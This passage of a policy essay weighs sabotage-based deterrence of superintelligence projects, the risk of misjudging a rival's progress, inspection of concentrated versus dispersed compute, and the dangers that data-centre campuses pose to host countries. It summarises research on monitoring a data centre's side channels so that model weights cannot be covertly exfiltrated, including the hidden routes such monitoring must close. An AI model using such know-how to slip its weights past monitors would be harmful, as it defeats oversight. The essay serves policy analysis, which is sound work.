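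The nuclear comparison is weak here because a submarine that survives a first strike can only retaliate, whereas a campus that survives can keep building what the rival fears. Protecting campuses therefore reassures rivals only if no single campus could win a decisive lead. Mazarr believes none could, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a recursion could put one state far ahead before the others caught up. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so the choice between these views rests on forecasts.

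*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence will depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable and could lead to nuclear escalation. SL5's isolated networks, vetted staff and shielded rooms would block most covert routes but do almost nothing to stop a missile. A single SL5 campus would thus leave a frightened rival with a missile strike as its main option, and one strike could end the project. A second SL5 site would reduce the temptation to strike, since destroying one site would no longer be enough.

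Wildeford and Delaney describe another policy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

### Misjudging a rival's progress

A state that relies on sabotage has to know when to use it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the United States and China would often get this wrong. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but counting them does not show how a country is using them. American officials might think China was stockpiling chips for a dash to superintelligence when it wanted them for a national cloud service. They might also miss a better algorithm that needs little computing. The DeepSeek-R1 model of January 2025 surprised many American officials and developers because it had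 cost so much less than its American rivals.

Arnold expects development spread across many laboratories and worksites to be even harder to track. The figures in the table are invented and based on a rival beginning a dash in one year out of fifty.

| | Few large campuses | Many scattered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real dash sets off an alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year without a dash | 5% | 15% |
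| Chance that an alarm is real | 27% | 8% |
| Real dashes missed | 10% | 40% |

Most alarms are false whether compute is concentrated or scattered, because dashes are rare. If a government is sure a strike would work and considers domination by its rival ten times as bad as the war a strike would start, it should attack after an alarm when the rival's compute is concentrated but not when it is scattered. If it considers domination twenty times as bad, it should attack in both cases, and more than nine in ten of the attacks on scattered sites would hit a country that was not making a dash.

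Each side can also infer that the other is making this calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state strikes first because it expects its rival to strike on suspicion. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for much the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. They also think somewhat vague limits can still work. For example, American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

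A developer can make rivals less likely to misjudge a campus by keeping different kinds of work at separate sites. If a campus serves only older models, and outsiders can confirm this, a rival has little reason to attack it. A campus that mixes public services with secret research encourages rivals to assume the worst.

### Inspecting a few sites or many

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will lead to agreements that include inspections, because no wary state would accept a halt it could not check. Inspection would be much easier if compute were concentrated at a few large sites. Inspectors need guards, cameras and monitoring equipment at every site, and satellites can confirm that nobody has built another gigawatt campus.

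MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes how inspectors might monitor one site. They would tap the cables that carry data in and out, and look for hidden ways around the taps, such as radio signals or vibrations in the cooling water. Enclosures, jamming, sensors and surprise visits would limit secret traffic to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model of 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The materials would cost an estimated 1% or less of what the monitored chips and other equipment cost, not counting staff. The study took three weeks, and it is uncertain whether inspectors would find devices buried deep inside ordinary hardware.

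Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. The earlier formula for theft from several sites also gives the chance that they find at least one server with forbidden hardware, assuming a check never misses it. If 1% of servers are altered, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, whether the campus has 10,000 servers or 100,000. To be equally sure about each of twenty small sites, inspectors would need 300 checks at each, or 6,000 in all.

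Sampling declared sites won't reveal undeclared ones. But a state with more hidden sites is more likely to be caught, just as an owner with more sites is more likely to suffer a theft, because one discovery is enough. If each hidden site has an independent 10% chance of discovery per year, a state with twenty of them has an 88% chance of exposure within a year. A single hidden site is safer for the state, provided it is small enough to hide. If methods keep improving at their past rate, such sites will also be able to do more.

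An agreement might therefore ask states to concentrate their computing. The reader who defended MAIM suggested that states might agree to centralise it, declare its location and leave it unhardened, so that each could still disable the other's. A developer who fears strikes would choose nearly the opposite, and if the agreement collapsed, every party would be left with a few exposed campuses. Inspections also conflict with SL5, because its rules keep visitors such as foreign inspectors away from the weights. MIRI's proposal tries to reduce this conflict by having an automated system or a trusted third party check the traffic without revealing its contents.

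### Neighbours and host countries

According to Arnold, the MAIM proposal includes building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. This protects city residents but also makes an attack easier to justify, which suits people who want the threat of sabotage to be credible. Developers who hope to avoid an attack may object to these locations, and so may the people who live nearby.

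An AI campus far from any city can still put civilians at risk if it shares their power supply. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs among the predicted attacks. A strike on a shared power station would cut off homes and hospitals as well as chips, so a campus with its own generators would be safer for its neighbours. Rivals could also use propaganda, which Clancy and Naugle expect could amplify existing opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them. A developer with more sites would have more communities to keep on its side.

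Placing campuses in allied countries might bind the allies together. An attack on the host country would also hit the guest country's property and staff, much like an attack on a foreign military base, so the guest would have a stake in defending the host. This argument rests on an analogy, and there is better evidence, from the Gulf, that a campus exposes its host to attack. About a month after the March strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets there, alongside the arms maker Boeing, and later threatened Stargate UAE. Iran did not carry out that threat, but the UAE faced it because it had agreed to house American companies' computers.

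Dependence also gives each partner power over the other. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign AI to an air force that flies from another nation's airfields and could lose access to them. The owner of the chips can withdraw its models, and the host can cut off the electricity. Whether a data center abroad makes the owner's computing safer depends mostly on where it is. Amazon's customers recovered in regions that Iran's drones could not reach. A campus within range, however, gives an enemy an American target even if it cannot strike the United States itself.
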